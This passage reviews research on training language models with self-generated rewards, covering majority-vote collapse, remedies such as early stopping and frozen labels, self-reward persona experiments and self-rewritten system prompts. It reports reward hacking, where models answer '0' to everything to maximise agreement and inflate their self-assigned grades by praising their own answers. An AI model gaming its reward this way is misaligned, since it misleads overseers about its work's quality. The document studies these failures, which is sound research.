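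With 16 problems per step, the DAPO peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, or roughly 37% to 55% of the set. The decline therefore began during the first pass, so it did not require repeated problems.

The voting reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a less extreme case, from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its samples gave 0 for both questions, so both answers earned the full reward.

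Random rewards have also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores, so part of the early doubling may have had little to do with the votes. That doubt does not apply to the collapse, which came with a jump in the reward the model was optimising.

### From a wrong majority to one answer for everything

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a result much like He and colleagues' theorem, that majority-vote training makes a model always give its most likely answer, right or wrong. This alone does not explain the collapse, because it can raise accuracy. Suppose a model answers correctly 45% of the time, and its most likely answer is right on 60 of 100 questions. If training made it always give that answer, its accuracy would rise to 60%.

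Accuracy collapses because what the model learns on one question affects its answers to others. The voting reward is highest when all samples agree, and a model can make them agree on every question by always answering 0. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, giving the same answer every time is easier to learn than the mathematics.

The KL penalty in their experiment, with a weight of 0.001, was too weak to prevent this. Suppose the starting model had a one-in-a-million chance of ending any given solution with 0. Ending every solution that way, without changing the text before it, would add $\ln(10^6)$, or about 13.8, to the KL divergence, and the penalty would lower the reward by 0.014. Raising agreement from 60% to 100% would increase the reward by 0.4.

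Small training sets were safer, as in He and colleagues' experiments. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on just the 30 problems from AIME 2024, it soon gave nearly the same answer to a given problem every time, but accuracy did not collapse. Once all 32 sampled solutions to a problem agree, the model has nothing more to learn from it. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which the samples disagree, so training continues to push towards agreement.

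### Detecting and preventing collapse

Agreement among samples can be measured without correct answers, but it is hard to interpret. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked the share of samples that reached the most common result while Qwen2.5-7B trained on AIME 2024. The share rose whether the reward came from voting or from correct answers, but it rose much faster with voting, and accuracy did not improve to match. A rise in agreement is therefore normal, and only comparing it with accuracy shows when it is excessive. A sudden jump in both reward and KL divergence is a clearer warning, though by then the model may already have started to collapse.

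Tests on unrelated tasks can miss a collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after collapsing on mathematics, models trained with majority voting scored about the same as before on programming and general knowledge. This is probably because the collapse mostly damaged the final mathematical answer and left the reasoning before it largely intact. Rewards for confidence or low entropy affected other tasks differently, because they concentrated the model's probability on a very small set of tokens.

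Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. The same stopping point was also close to the best for the other test sets.
- **Fixed labels.** The starting model voted on every problem once, and training used those results throughout. This was much more stable and gave similar accuracy, so updating the labels during training brought little benefit.
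- **Easier problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the starting model did best. Three passes through this subset, roughly 1,090 steps at 16 problems per step, did not produce the collapse seen on the full set, and accuracy was comparable to training on all of DAPO with correct answers.

They chose the easier problems first by the share of correct solutions, which requires an answer key, and then by the share of solutions that agreed, which does not. Both methods worked, so agreement was reliable enough to select problems before training, even though it later became unreliable as a reward.

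Newer methods try to catch or prevent false agreement during training. Yang and colleagues' TTRL-Guard intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. Its reward still comes from the model's own answers, so an error the model makes consistently can persist. *Co-rewarding* checks whether the model gives consistent answers to differently worded versions of a problem. In some of its experiments, a larger model did the rewording, which is another outside input.

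*Co-RL* (Li, 2026) trains several models at once and rewards each according to the others' answers, which are outside data for that model. The models differ in family and size, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. If three models err independently on 30% of questions each, and those that err on a question always give the same wrong answer, their majority is wrong on 21.6% of questions, compared with 30% if they always err together. Without using correct answers, the method raised average scores on seven text benchmarks by 3.0% to 8.6% and reduced collapse.

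*Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that when a model wrote its own questions, the share of invalid ones grew with each round, and that selecting questions by how consistently the model answered them increased this share further. This may be because a question without a valid answer produces disagreement, which makes it look usefully difficult. The questions also became repetitive in ways that comparing their wording missed, because the same mathematical problem can be described in different words. The paper proposes training the model to reject invalid questions and using a frozen copy of the base model to compare pairs of questions for novelty.

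### Choosing one's own reward

A sudden fall in mathematical accuracy is easy to detect with an answer key, but there is no answer key for how cautious, warm or playful a model should be. If the judge changes along with the model, it may start giving high scores to the new behaviour, so its scores cannot show whether the change was an improvement.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, explored this with Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mainly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, it chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without being given any criteria. In half of the 60 runs, the model was asked what reward the response deserved. In the other half, it was told that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design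 choices separately.

Each run lasted 600 steps and used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Each group had 16 answers. Standard GRPO divides the difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. If 15 answers receive an 8 and one receives a 9, the 9 is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, so a one-point difference that arose by chance can have a large effect on training.

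The runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but no two ended up quite alike. Some models claimed human-like feelings or expressed love for the universe, one sounded like a loyal party member, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, some versions called themselves Llama-3 or the Guardian Angel of China.

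Some models also learned to inflate their grades, for example by praising the answer within the answer. One described its answer as a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10". Training rewarded the rating itself only for being a valid number, not for being high. But the rating was also the reward for the answer, so any text that led the model to give itself a higher number became more common.

The starting model was poor at grading its own answers. It gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9s. Because the grades barely distinguished one answer from another, chance differences early in training may have determined which persona developed. Runs with random rewards would help show how much the model's own choices contributed.

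Claims of feelings or consciousness are especially hard to interpret. The untrained model always denied having them and many trained versions claimed them, but many of those versions tended to answer "Yes" to any question. The experiment shows that 60 runs of self-reward need not lead to one stable set of preferences. However, it used one small model and gave it no criteria, so it provides little evidence about how a much more capable model would behave with a constitution.

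### Values in self-written prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) found more continuity in larger models, but did not train any of them. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, repeatedly rewrote their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each started with an empty prompt, wrote a draft, tested it in conversations with itself, and either adopted it or stopped. Each run instructed the model to become better, to become happier, or to do whatever it liked. Each model completed three runs per instruction, for a total of 54 runs.

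Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception or power-seeking as a value. To see where the values came from, Stroganov asked each original model to describe itself and compared that description with its final prompts. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available, but the other five models all ended closer to their own original description than to the other models'.

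The comparison is rough. Each text is checked for words from 14 groups, such as honesty, safety and playfulness, and two texts are scored from 0 to 1 by dividing the number of groups they share by the number that appear in either. The final prompts were closer to their own model's description by 0.03 (Grok-4) to 0.17 (GPT-4o). The original descriptions were all very similar, since they usually contained 11 to 13 of the 14 groups.

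A single group can account for most of such a difference. Suppose a final prompt contains 8 groups, and two models each write a description containing 12. If 7 of the 8 appear in the first description and 6 in the second, the overlaps are 7/13 (0.54) and 6/14 (0.43).

The word search also produces errors. It counts any word containing "harm" as a reference to safety, so the phrase "resilient harmony" in one of Grok-4's final prompts would count as one. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of four core groups (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) disappeared from one version of the prompt to the next.

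Even a perfect word count would measure only the text of the prompts. In one run, GPT-4o rewrote its prompt 101 times. Stroganov had GPT-4o compare answers written under earlier and later versions of its prompts, without telling it which was which. In all 20 comparisons, its choice changed when the order of the answers was reversed. If the rewriting barely affected the answers, it is unsurprising that the stated values survived.

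In 18 comparisons, GPT-5.1 preferred answers from its older prompts 8 times and from its newer ones 3 times, and showed no consistent preference in the other 7, even though it had adopted each new version as an improvement. In 631 notes explaining such decisions, no model mentioned that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance. This weakness could also affect self-training, where a judge's mistaken approval changes the model's weights.

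Rewriting a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the original model still interprets each new version. In Zhong's experiment, every update changed both the model that answered and the model that chose the reward. The two studies also used very different models and tasks, so they don't show whether greater capability makes values more stable.

### Which remedies bring outside data back

Some remedies reintroduce outside data, though not always into the training set.

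| Remedy | Does it bring in outside data? | How that data affects the model |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks on held-out answers | Yes, new human judgments | Only if developers use the results to choose a model or change the training |
| Replayed human preference data | Yes, outside prompts, answers and labels | Directly, through the training loss |
| Frozen judge | No new data if it is a copy of the starting model; yes if it is another model | Its labels or scores shape every update |
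| Early stopping | Yes if it uses correct answers or human ratings; no if it uses a fixed step limit or a jump in KL divergence | Only through the choice of when to stop |

Early stopping can have a large effect with very little outside information. If a developer uses correct answers only to choose among 16 saved versions of a model, the choice conveys at most 4 bits, since 4 yes-or-no questions can identify one of 16 options. Yet it may determine whether the developer keeps a model at its peak or one that gives the same answer to everything. Replaying 2,000 human-labelled pairs can convey up to 2,000 bits from the labels alone. Replayed pairs can also come from a model's judgments, as in DICE, which used GPT-4's scores.

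The set used for early stopping also has to be large enough to detect a drop in accuracy. With 174 questions, one answer per question and an accuracy of about 50%, the standard error is nearly 4 percentage points, so a collapse would be noticeable but a slow decline of a point or two would not.

A frozen judge keeps the standard from changing, but it can still reward bad answers. The log-probability reward that led to collapse in Mittal and colleagues' experiment came from a frozen model. Shafayat and colleagues' frozen labels were safer, probably because each problem had one fixed result that new text could not change. A frozen judge that scores new answers is easier to exploit, because training can keep pushing the model toward text that the judge overrates.

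Comparing a model with a frozen copy of itself can help detect changes in its values, but it cannot show whether the original values were good. People can judge that, but only if they see how the model behaves and not just how it describes itself. Early stopping is also harder to apply to values, because someone first has to decide which changes in a model's character count as a decline.
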